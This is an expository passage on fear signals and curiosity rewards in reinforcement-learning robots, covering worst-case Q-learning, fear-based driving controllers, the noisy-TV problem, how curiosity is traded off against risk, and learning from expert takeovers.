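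Researchers had already seen excessive fear in a physical robot. In *An autonomous social robot in fear*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2014) worked with Maggie, a wheeled robot in their laboratory, which also had a music player and a charging dock. Maggie had needs for energy, entertainment, quiet and company. Its wellbeing was 100 minus the sum of its unmet needs, and its reward was the change in wellbeing.

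Two men took turns visiting the robot. Perico always stroked or complimented it. Alvaro usually did the same, but in 5 of their 37 interactions while the robot was learning, he hit or insulted it, which raised its need for company by 10.

Ordinary Q-learning would not have taught Maggie to avoid Alvaro, because it estimates average results. If each friendly interaction had removed 15 points of loneliness, the average interaction with him would have been worth (32 × 15 − 5 × 10) / 37, or about 11.6. Castro-González and colleagues therefore gave the robot another estimate, which records its worst experience:

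$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\bigl(Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a),\; r + \gamma V_{\text{worst}}(s')\bigr)$$

Here V_worst is the value of the least harmful option in the next situation, judged by these worst-case estimates. The robot classified a situation as dangerous when Q_worst fell below −10. For Alvaro's presence, this happened at the 182nd of about 700 actions. From then on, a fear motive jumped to 19.9 whenever he was near. Fear then outranked loneliness, which could reach only 17.8. Only the need for energy, which could reach 20, could outrank fear.

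The robot then learned for itself how to respond to the danger. When Alvaro came up to it and stayed there, the robot learned to go to the dock or the music player. In a second experiment, Alvaro followed the robot until he got bored, and the robot learned to keep still.

The researchers compared 80-minute sessions with and without fear. Alvaro harmed Maggie in 6 of their 23 interactions when the robot had no fear. When it had fear, he never harmed it because they didn't interact at all. Fear therefore also prevented friendly contact, which was most of what he offered, even though Maggie's purpose was to interact with people. Maggie's average wellbeing was slightly lower with fear (86.7 compared with 87.8), partly because fear counted as an unmet need, but its wellbeing stayed above 85 for more of the session (69.5 percent compared with 65 percent). The comparison involved only one robot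 and two people, so it demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the benefit would usually be.

Maggie's fear was permanent because the worst-case estimate can fall but never rise. Alvaro could have been kind for days without changing it. Castro-González and colleagues liken this to a phobia or post-traumatic stress disorder. Intrinsic fear has a similar weakness, because a danger buffer that never discards anything will still hold pictures of a staircase after someone puts a gate across it. Permanent records keep an agent from forgetting dangers, but they also make it hard for the agent to learn that a danger has passed.

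Avoidance makes the problem worse, since an agent that always leaves never collects the evidence that would correct its fear. The can collector did something similar when it stopped searching on a low battery after one bad result. Psychologists describe a comparable pattern in people with long-term pain, who may avoid movement for fear of being hurt and so never find out that it has become safe. Mahajan's *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* gives a mathematical account of how restricted information can make pain chronic. A designer could let a robot's old fears fade slowly or have the robot test them from a safe distance. A reward for curiosity could also encourage it to look again.

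### Fear in navigation and driving

Fear can also change how a robot plans its movements. *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025) builds on model predictive control, a standard method in which a robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first part and then plans again. A designer normally fixes the planner's priorities in advance, such as how much clearance matters compared with speed. In this system, a learning agent adjusts the priorities as the robot moves, using raw data from its surroundings.

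Usai and Rizzo model the design on the "low road", a fast fear pathway in the brain. A filter for incoming data represents the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The learning agent represents the amygdala, which is central to fear, and the planner represents the connection between the brainstem and the cerebellum.

The researchers compared their fear-based system in simulation with an ordinary predictive controller and with artificial potential fields, which treat the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. They report that it adapted better and needed less computation. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025), in one scene with moving hazards it kept about 3.1 metres away from them, while the two conventional robots came within 30 and 80 centimetres.

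A robot that always kept 3.1 metres away could not pass anyone in a corridor, so more clearance is not always better. A designer could also make an ordinary planner keep its distance by giving clearance more weight. The learned part should add the ability to be careful near serious hazards and less careful near minor ones, and a single distance doesn't measure that. Usai describes the system as very reactive and best suited to quick, short-term decisions. The team is now working on a slower "high road" for longer-term ones.

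A driving system from 2026 already combines a fast response with a slower one. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, gave a simulated car several networks that predict what will happen over the next few steps if it takes a particular action. The fear signal combines the predicted risk of a collision with the uncertainty of the prediction:

$$\text{fear} = \beta\,\bar p_{\text{collision}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar\sigma$$

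With β = 0.5, a collision risk of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2 give a fear of 0.4. Fear raises a running signal called nervousness, and its absence raises another called calmness. A long-term policy drives the car while calmness is higher. When nervousness is higher, a short-term policy takes over and brakes at least as hard as the most threatening nearby vehicle requires. The required deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the available distance. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second with 20 metres available, the car must slow by 2.5 metres per second every second.

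The car got through the busiest of three simulated junctions without a collision in 97.1 percent of episodes, compared with 96.7 percent for the best of 14 other systems. That difference is smaller than the variation between rounds of training. Over six junctions in a row, the car succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent for FNI-RL, the best of three other systems in that test. FNI-RL is an earlier system that derives fear from the current situation without taking into account the action the car is about to take.

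Rong and colleagues call the car's driving somewhat aggressive. At the busiest junction, it usually had about 1.1 seconds before it would hit the nearest traffic at its current speed, and 12 of the 14 rivals left more time. Its fear signal is low when the networks predict no collision, so it can drive fast and close to other cars for most of the journey.

### What the brain analogy adds

Most of these fear signals are predictions of risk. F is a classifier that estimates the chance of a catastrophe, and Maggie's fear is a worst-case estimate with a threshold. The calmness and nervousness in *Brain-SAD*, which Rong and colleagues link to the brain chemicals serotonin and norepinephrine, are both running averages of the same fear value. If the two fade at the same rate, comparing them soon becomes equivalent to checking one average of predicted risk against a threshold.

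Rong and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed at a moderately busy junction. Taking the predictions out of the switch between policies left its choice close to random, but lowered the success rate only from 97.6 to 96.0 percent. Removing the fear cost from the long-term policy had a larger effect, lowering its success rate when it drove alone from 97.3 to 93.6 percent. The biggest drop came when the short-term policy drove alone. Its success rate fell from 93.3 to 92.0 percent without the braking rule, and to 82.0 percent without fixed limits on steering and acceleration as well. Predicted risk clearly helped the car, but simple limits not based on neuroscience helped more. Usai and Rizzo's comparisons can't separate the effect of brain-inspired design in this way, because their system differs from its rivals both in learning its priorities and in following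 the brain's layout.

The analogy has been more useful as a source of designs. The idea of a parent who passes on fear led Sanchez and colleagues to train an agent on other agents' mistakes, which a designer thinking only about penalties might not have tried. Brain research also suggests how to divide work between fast and slow controllers. In *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*, Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues gave a simulated prey animal three controllers: a reflex produced by simulated evolution, a set of learned habits, and a planner that simulates possible actions. The reflex took over when the predator was close and the prey had recently suffered much more pain than it expected. The planner took over when events were surprising but less urgent, and habits handled the rest. They report that in some situations this arrangement had clear advantages over one or two controllers.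 It also makes sense as engineering, because planning is too slow when a predator is close.

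## Curiosity as a reward for learning

A curiosity reward draws an agent towards things it can't yet predict, while a fear signal keeps it away from possible harm. According to Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), the psychologist William James saw the same opposition in living things, believing that curiosity leads organisms to explore their surroundings and that fear turns them away from the risks of the unfamiliar.

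The agent adds the curiosity reward to whatever it earns from its task:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{curiosity}}$$

The designer picks β, the weight given to the curiosity reward. This extra reward helps most when the task's own rewards are rare. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) started agents in a maze from the video game Doom, 350 steps from the only reward. Agents without curiosity never learned to find it, but in two of three runs the agent with curiosity learned to reach it every time.

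### Four ways to compute the reward

Suppose the inspection robot enters the unmapped room and finds two unlabelled buttons, each beside a lamp. The steady button always lights its lamp, and the random button lights its lamp half the time. For each button, the robot starts with a probability of 1/3 that the button always works, 1/3 that it never works and 1/3 that it works at random, so the robot expects each lamp to light with probability 1/2. Both lamps light on the first press, but the random button's lamp stays dark on the second.

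The oldest curiosity reward is prediction error. Pathak and colleagues compute it as

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

where φ turns a camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the hat marks the agent's prediction, and η sets the scale. For a lamp, the squared gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted probability is enough. The first press of either button earns 0.25. The robot then expects each lamp to light with probability 5/6, so the second press earns 0.03 at the steady button and 0.69 at the random one.

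A novelty reward depends on how familiar a situation is. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne held that something is less novel the more often and the more recently one has met it, and the more it resembles things one already knows. A common formula uses only the first of these:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in the situation. Counting is little use to a robot with a camera, because the robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead train one network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The copy is poor for images unlike those the agent has already seen, so the copying error can measure novelty.

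Information gain measures how much an outcome o changes the agent's beliefs about the possibilities θ:

$$\text{gain}(o)=\sum_{\theta} p(\theta\mid o)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

When a lamp lights on the first press, the probability that the lamp's button always works rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the probability that it works at random stays at 1/3, and the probability that it never works falls to 0. The agent gains 2/3 × log₂ 2, or about 0.67 bits, of information. To decide what to do next, the agent averages the gain over the outcomes it thinks possible, which gives the expected information gain.

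Learning progress is the fall in the agent's average prediction error:

$$r_t=\bar e_{\text{earlier}}-\bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

In the button example, the recent average covers the last two presses, and the earlier average covers the two before that. The table gives all four rewards, using the simple forms of prediction error and novelty. The rewards have different scales, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

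| Reward | Steady, 4th press | Random, 4th press | Steady, 10th press | Random, 10th press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Novelty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0 |

The fourth press of the steady button still provides some information, because if the lamp stayed dark, the robot would know that the button works at random. Learning progress is higher for the random button at that point, since discovering that a button is random counts as learning. By the tenth press, a robot rewarded for information or learning progress has no reason to stay at either button, but one rewarded for prediction error will keep pressing the random button forever.

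### The noise trap

The noisy-TV problem is named after an imaginary agent that is rewarded for prediction error and can't stop watching static on a television. Some prediction error comes from the agent's own ignorance, which it can remove by gathering more experience, and some comes from randomness in the world, which no amount of experience removes. A reward for raw error includes both kinds. Simple rewards based on counting how often an image has been seen also fail in front of a real screen, because every frame of static is a new image.

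Anything too complex for an agent to model can trap it just as noise can, and some of these things are dangerous. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that a robot seeking prediction error might keep running fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall.

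Burda and colleagues encountered the trap by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a boundary the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, while agents without any special exploration method can reliably reach about 2,500.

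Pathak and colleagues tried to keep noise out of the prediction by training φ on a side task, in which a network infers an action from the images before and after it. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with this task, so the training doesn't push φ to represent them. When the researchers filled 40 percent of the agent's view with static, it still got a perfect score on a slightly easier version of the Doom task.

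The method can't screen out noise that the agent itself causes. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Rewarding learning progress deals with the trap more directly. An agent watching static keeps making large prediction errors, but they don't shrink, so its reward is zero on average. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed this reward as a correction to his earlier idea of rewarding mismatches between prediction and reality. He tested it in a partly random simulated world with 100 states. The agent's prediction error for the learnable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

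However, the agent has to measure progress separately within each kind of situation, as the table does for each button. Otherwise, when the robot walks from the random button to the steady one, its drop in error from 0.25 to almost zero would count as progress, though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that rewarding such drops makes a robot keep switching between activities.

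Learning progress is also hard to measure in large neural networks, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. Hou, An and Du (2025) propose one in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. A second network learns to estimate the expected error of the previous version of the agent's model, and the reward is the logarithm of that error minus the logarithm of the current error. If the expected error is 0.4 and the current error is 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. If both are 0.25, the reward is zero. In noisy simulated environments, their agent explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with rival curiosity rewards.

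In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) contrast the open-ended curiosity of most agents built to be curious with a person's curiosity about a particular question, which stops once the person has the answer. They built a simple simulated agent whose curiosity works like the person's. A robot with this kind of curiosity would have natural moments to recharge between questions.

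### Why curious game players avoided dying

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents' only reward was prediction error. The researchers also removed the end-of-episode signal, which a learning agent normally receives when the game is over.

When that signal arrives, the agent updates its estimates as though it will receive no more reward. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so an agent with the signal loses reward by dying, whatever it is curious about. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. With negative rewards, the agent would try to end the game as fast as possible, as the over-fearful agent in Sidewalk did when it stepped into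 the road. In both cases, the signal gives the agent a motive unrelated to curiosity.

Without the signal, the agent's estimates continue past the end of one game into the start of the next. Death becomes "just another transition", and the agent has no reason to avoid it unless what follows is dull.

The agents avoided dying anyway, because death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the original wall. Staying alive therefore earned the agents more curiosity reward, and they scored points as a by-product.

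Curious agents scored more than randomly acting ones in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images, but did worse in a few. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to higher scores because game designers guide players from one new thing to the next. Their account of death fits the agents' behaviour, but they did not test it directly by varying where death sent the agent.

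This caution comes from dying many times, and it doesn't always help the agent progress. Pathak and colleagues had earlier trained a Mario agent on curiosity alone, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies. It never got past a pit 38 percent of the way through the first level. Crossing the pit took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent always fell in and died, so it had no evidence that anything lay beyond.

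### What the restart contributes

How cautious a curiosity reward makes an agent depends on how much familiar territory the agent must repeat after dying. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step in new territory and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so that staying there is worth 100. If death sends it back to the start, and it needs 20 steps, worth only 0.1 each, to reach new territory again, its future is worth about 84, so it loses about 16 by dying. If the game restarted it only two steps back, it would lose less than 2.

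If death ended everything and the agent's estimates reflected this, the agent would lose the full 100 by dying. Burda and colleagues argue in their paper on random networks that this makes an agent too cautious for a game. They imagine a player, Alice, attempting a risky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay the opening. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents driven only by curiosity found more rooms when their estimates continued past death, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level.

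A physical robot may be unable to restart after it is destroyed. If it learned in a simulator that allowed restarts, it will act as though destruction were a loss of 16 when the true loss is 100. The danger grows the longer it explores, and a theorem on exploration describes conditions under which an agent that never stops exploring ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

Curiosity encourages dying instead of discouraging it if the agent restarts somewhere new. Suppose each death puts the agent in a newly generated level, where each of the first 20 steps earns a reward of 2. Dying then increases the agent's total reward by about 18. A robot that people carry to an unfamiliar workshop after every breakdown would have a similar incentive to break down. Damage itself could also raise a reward based on prediction error, since a bent wheel would make the robot's predictions about its own body less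 accurate.

Burda and colleagues guarded against a related problem with game points. If an agent's estimate of future points continued past death, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They therefore estimated future points only up to the agent's death and used a separate estimate for curiosity rewards that continued past it.

An agent that learns to avoid dying may still seek out danger. In one game, an agent rewarded for novelty as well as points often kept playing with dangerous objects after it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agent had little experience of them. Losing a life could itself produce a spike in the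 novelty reward. A game agent can start again after a fatal mistake, but a robot with the same habit would spend its time near objects likely to break it.

### Curious robots

Physical robots have used curiosity rewards for almost two decades. Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate, and rewarded it for learning progress. The robot began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing. The newer studies described here took place entirely in simulation.

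In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) studied a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. It had to obey commands, such as to touch the top of the yellow pillar. Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands, of which the robot practised only 60. Its curiosity reward was a form of information gain, measured by how much each observation changed its beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensations. It also earned rewards for carrying out commands and for varying its movements.

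After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity succeeded at 85.1 percent of the commands they had never practised. Robots without curiosity succeeded at 41 percent, but reached 80.8 percent after twice as much training, so curiosity mainly sped up learning. Vocabulary size mattered at least as much. With only 48 possible commands, the success rate of curious robots fell to 29 percent. Trials ended only when the robot succeeded or after 30 steps, so the robots never had to learn which exploratory actions might damage them.

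*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) used curiosity to improve a robot's vision. A simulated arm with a humanlike hand moved in front of a camera while a network learned to compress and reconstruct each image. In the baseline, the robot earned a reward for images that the network reconstructed badly. The researchers then added a second reward for movements whose visual results the robot failed to predict. After 10 million steps, the reconstruction error was 6.8 percent lower with the second reward than in the baseline.

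The second reward also encouraged large, jerky movements, because a big swing of the arm changes the image more and is harder to predict. To correct this, the researchers compared each error e with b, the error that a slowly updated network expects for that situation and action:

$$r=\max\bigl(0,\ \log e-\log b\bigr)$$

A wild swing with an error of 0.8 receives no reward if the expected error is also 0.8. A gentle push with an error of 0.2 receives a reward of about 0.7 if the expected error is 0.1. With this reward, the arm moved more smoothly and the reconstruction error was 14.5 percent below the baseline. The spread between repeated runs was about 2 to 4 percent, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Fluctuating noise would still receive a small reward, because the formula ignores errors below the expected level but rewards those above it.

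When the researchers added objects to the scene, the robot with the extra reward moved an average of 5.5 of them by over 5 centimetres per round of training, compared with 4.6 for the baseline. The largest displacement rose from 12.2 to 17.9 centimetres. These bigger disturbances gave the network more to learn from, and its reconstruction of the objects improved by 17 percent. The robot was not rewarded for avoiding damage to the objects or itself.

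## Choosing between safety and curiosity

An agent with both a fear signal and a curiosity reward needs a rule for how to act when the two conflict. Designers can add the two with weights, set a hard limit on danger, give control to whichever drive is stronger, or treat curiosity as a need that the agent can satisfy. A robot with the same estimates of danger and novelty may act quite differently under each rule.

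### Four ways to settle the conflict

Suppose the inspection robot comes to an unexplored corridor. Going in has a curiosity reward of 3, and the robot estimates a 10 percent chance of damage. Staying out is worth 0. Under a weighted sum, the designer picks a damage weight w, and the value of going in is

$$\text{value}=\text{curiosity reward}-w\times P(\text{damage})$$

With a weight of 20, the value is 3 − 2 = 1 and the robot enters, but with a weight of 40 it is 3 − 4 = −1 and the robot stays out. Reward and risk cancel at a weight of 30, where the penalty for a certain breakdown equals the reward from ten such corridors.

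The weight is hard to set because the scale of curiosity rewards changes. A reward for prediction error is largest where the robot's predictions are worst. In a building that is new to the robot, the same corridor might give a reward of 6 instead of 3, so even a robot with a weight of 40 would go in, since 6 − 4 = 2. A fixed weight can therefore lead a robot to take the most risk in the places it knows least about. Butz and Pedersen (2009) worked on this problem in *The Scared Robot*, studying how to scale two partly conflicting drives in a simulated robot arm.

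A hard limit applies regardless of the size of the reward. If the designer forbids any action with more than a 5 percent chance of damage, the robot stays out of the corridor even for a reward of 300. But the robot can enter a corridor with an estimated risk of 4.9 percent and not one with 5.1 percent, although its estimates are unlikely to be that precise. Below the limit, risk doesn't affect the robot's choice unless the designer also subtracts a penalty for it from the reward.

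Whether the robot may enter the corridor also depends on whether the limit applies to each action or to an average. If the robot enters on one trip in four and the other trips carry no risk, its average risk is 2.5 percent, which a 5 percent limit on the average would allow.

A switch lets the strongest drive alone control the robot until that drive weakens. Suppose the robot can enter the corridor quickly, for a reward of 3 and a 10 percent risk, or creep along the wall, for a reward of 2.5 and a 2 percent risk. A weighted sum with a weight of 20 on risk favours creeping, which scores 2.1 against 1. A 5 percent limit on risk also allows only creeping. With a switch, curiosity has a strength of 3 and fear 2, so the robot follows curiosity and enters quickly. If the weight is 40, fear rises to 4 and the robot stays out, although creeping would still score 1.7. The robot does not creep in either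 case, though that is the sensible compromise. A switch can also make the robot dither when two drives are close in strength.

A switch makes it easier for people to follow what the robot is doing, because it acts on one motive at a time. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, used one in a simulated version of Reachy, a robot with a head, arms and antennae. Reachy had needs for food, drink and play, and it babbled to ask for whichever was furthest below its set point. The 28 volunteers had to work out which babble meant a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear.

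Reachy's need for play also shows how a designer can make curiosity satiable. The robot's level of curiosity satisfaction starts at its set point of 0.5 and then decays:

$$H(t)=0.5\,e^{-t/8}$$

Here t is the number of steps since the robot last received the teddy. After 8 steps the level is 0.18, a shortfall of 0.32. Hunger and thirst decay more slowly, so their shortfalls are 0.24 and 0.28. Reachy asks to play because that shortfall is the largest. The teddy brings the level back to 0.5, which leaves thirst with the largest shortfall. Heikkinen and colleagues were studying how people and robots learn to understand each other, so they did not test whether satiable curiosity makes a robot safer.

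A robot whose need for novelty can be satisfied would probably stay out of the corridor most of the time. Suppose the reward is 3 only after a long time without novelty, and falls to 1.5 when the need is half satisfied. With a damage weight of 20, the half-satisfied robot stays out, because 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. It could also meet the need somewhere safer. But a robot that had spent a month in familiar rooms would take risks more readily than one that had just explored a new floor, so the designer would want to limit how strong the need can become.

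### Fear that prevents its own correction

All of these rules rely on the robot's estimate of danger. Suppose the true chance of damage in the corridor is 2 percent. With a weight of 40 on damage, going in would be worth 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, but the robot estimates the chance at 10 percent and stays out. Because it never enters, it never makes the many harmless trips that would lower its estimate. If it had instead estimated a 10 percent risk at 2 percent, it would have gone in, suffered damage about once in ten trips and raised its estimate.

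*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) describes the same asymmetry in people who avoid a restaurant after one bad meal, and credits the name to Denrell and March. A learner that goes back to what it rates highly and avoids what it rates poorly corrects its overestimates but keeps its underestimates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that this bias remains even if the learner tries the worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it. Most learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability also end up underestimating an option's value.

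Some mice behave as this account predicts. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen et al.) models the behaviour of 26 mice that met a harmless new object in a familiar arena. All of them began by approaching cautiously, nose first with the tail behind. Twelve became confident and later lost interest, five became confident and stayed interested, and nine never approached confidently.

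In the model, each mouse weighs an urge to explore against the chance that a predator will detect it, which it expects to rise the longer it stays. A bold mouse starts with a low, loosely held estimate of this chance. It stays for two steps, then three, then four, and after ten visits its estimate is close to zero. A timid mouse starts with a high, firmly held estimate and leaves after two steps every time. Two safe steps reveal little about what would happen on the fourth, so after ten visits its estimate has barely changed. Shen et al. call this self-censoring. A robot that only looks into the corridor from the doorway could likewise keep a high estimate of the danger, even if it visits every night.

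The model could not be used to tell from a mouse's behaviour whether the mouse expected more danger or cared more about the worst outcomes. The same is true of the robot in the corridor. A robot with a damage weight of 40 and an estimated risk of 10 percent values going in at −1, and so does one with a weight of 20 and an estimated risk of 20 percent. Both turn away, so an observer could not tell them apart. The difference matters to a designer trying to fix the problem, because more evidence can correct the risk estimate but not the damage weight.

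Curiosity can break the loop by making the agent collect the missing evidence. *Realization of Efficient Exploration by Self-Generating Evaluation Considering Curiosity and Fear Indices* (2025) began with an agent that treated unpredictable sensor readings as a sign of danger. The agent moved around a simulated grid where each square vibrated weakly, moderately or strongly. The goal was at least 19 moves from the start, and each trial allowed up to 100 moves. Whenever the agent crossed into a zone with a different vibration, its predictions briefly got worse and it received a low rating. It ended up circling near the start, and later in the experiment it used all 100 moves in every trial without reaching the goal.

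The researchers replaced the single rating with two and averaged them. The curiosity rating is highest when prediction errors and their rate of change are both moderate, which suggests that there is something left to learn. The fear rating drops when errors are large, especially if they are still growing. Agents with both ratings learned a route to the goal, and learned a new route when the researchers changed the layout after 400 trials. A simpler version that used the size of the errors but not their trend also worked, though less consistently.

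The average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it clearly removed the agent's excessive fear. But the vibrations never broke the simulated robot, so the experiment can't establish how much protection remained. A reward for curiosity sends the agent to places it fears whether or not they are dangerous, because it can't tell which ones are until it has the evidence.

### Feariosity and learning from a takeover

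Several recent systems for driving robots try to make exploration less dangerous while preserving it. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear and curiosity in a single model for ground vehicles that learn to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The model is used in two places, one of which is a constraint on the policy that evaluates potential hazards and restricts how the vehicle may respond to them, while still encouraging it to explore unknown areas.

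Feariosity also sets the chance that the agent trains on each step in the vehicle's store of past experience, according to how threatening and how unfamiliar the step was. Suppose the store holds 10,000 ordinary steps and 10 near-collisions. If the agent sampled evenly, near-collisions would make up about 0.1 percent of its training. If each near-collision were 100 times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary step, they would make up about 9 percent. Sampling near-collisions more often addresses the weakness that led Lipton and colleagues to add a separate danger network.

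Hu, Mo and colleagues report that in both simulation and the real world, the vehicles needed less data and performed better by the end of training. In use, they succeeded more often, drove more efficiently and handled changed conditions better. The researchers take this as evidence for imitating the brain's balance between fear and curiosity. But a constraint on risk and a preference for informative data would help for ordinary engineering reasons, whether or not the designer called them fear and curiosity.

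Two of the same researchers later took part in a project that uses curiosity to make the robot more cautious. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call their system SAGE. Its fear signal combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of the prediction, much as in *Brain-SAD*. When fear F exceeds a threshold τ, an expert takes over the driving. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. Curiosity C is the error in the robot's latest prediction, and it sets the threshold:

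$$\tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

The function ρ converts C to a scale on which 0 means familiar and 1 means very unfamiliar. Suppose the threshold ranges from 0.7 in a familiar place to 0.3 in a very unfamiliar one. If fear is 0.5, the robot keeps driving in the familiar place, but the expert takes over in the very unfamiliar one. The expert then stays in control for a short time so that a momentary spike in fear doesn't cause rapid switching.

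This gives the robot a way around the feedback problem. It still visits the place it fears, with a better driver in control, and records what happens. If nothing bad happens, its predictions of danger can fall. It also learns to imitate the expert, with a weight that depends on how much better it judges the expert's action to be than its own:

$$\omega=e^{\,Q(s,\,a_{\text{expert}})-Q(s,\,a_{\text{robot}})}$$

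An action that the robot rates one unit better than its own gets a weight of about 2.7, and an action one unit worse gets about 0.37. The robot can therefore improve on the expert. In one test, another vehicle repeatedly cut across the robot's path. The expert usually stopped abruptly, but over nine rounds of driving and retraining the robot learned to pass behind the other vehicle.

SAGE also limits average fear during training. It multiplies fear by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the robot's estimates. It raises λ when average fear is above the limit and lowers it when average fear is below. At any moment this works as a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the acceptable level of fear and training finds the weight. For the corridor, the designer would no longer have to guess between 20 and 40.

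For crashes, the researchers wanted something closer to a hard limit, so they looked for a penalty large enough that no route ending in a crash could ever look better than a safe one. They arrived at

$$c^*=\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)}+\frac{\lambda}{\gamma^H}-\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where the r terms are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step, and H is the largest number of steps between the point where a crash becomes inevitable and the crash itself. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9, H = 5 and λ = 1, the penalty is about 8.6. The calculation subtracts fear only once from each route, however, while the learning rule subtracts it at every step. With these numbers, a safe route that earns nothing and has a fear of 1 throughout is worth −9, which is worse than crashing immediately. Such constant fear should be rare, but this is the same flaw that made the over-fearful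 agent in Sidewalk step into the road.

In four real indoor courses, two of them with a moving obstacle, a small ground vehicle trained with SAGE reached its goal in all 80 attempts. A conventional planner succeeded in 58, and all of its failures came on the courses with moving obstacles. HG-DAgger, an established method that also learns from expert takeovers, succeeded in 70. This comparison is the most informative because it suggests that SAGE benefits from how it uses its expert, beyond the benefit of having one. In simulated traffic that the researchers deliberately made hostile, SAGE collided in 13.2 percent of unseen scenarios, compared with 29.0 percent for FNI-RL and 43.8 percent for a standard learning agent.

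The approach needs an expert that can handle the place the robot fears. When the researchers moved a simulated car to a new route, the expert was a policy already trained on that route. No such policy exists for an unexplored corridor, so the robot would have to call a person or fall back on cautious rules. Hu, Huang and colleagues also warn that the robot's fear can be badly wrong when sensors fail, so it may ask for help too late or when it doesn't need any.

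### Seeking control instead of avoiding danger

An agent may stay safe without predicting damage if it prefers situations it can control. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this in a grid world with walls, ice that made the agent slip at random, and lava that killed it. The agent started in a corner room whose only exit was a narrow gap beside lava. It could then reach the largest unexplored area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable path.

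The researchers compared rewards for novelty and information gain with a reward for empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{\omega(a\mid s)} I(S';A\mid s)$$

Here I is the information that the action A carries about the next state S′, and the agent uses the mix of actions ω that maximizes it. On ordinary floor, the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and each action reliably has a different result, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Its empowerment would be zero if the result were equally random whatever it did, or if the agent were dead.

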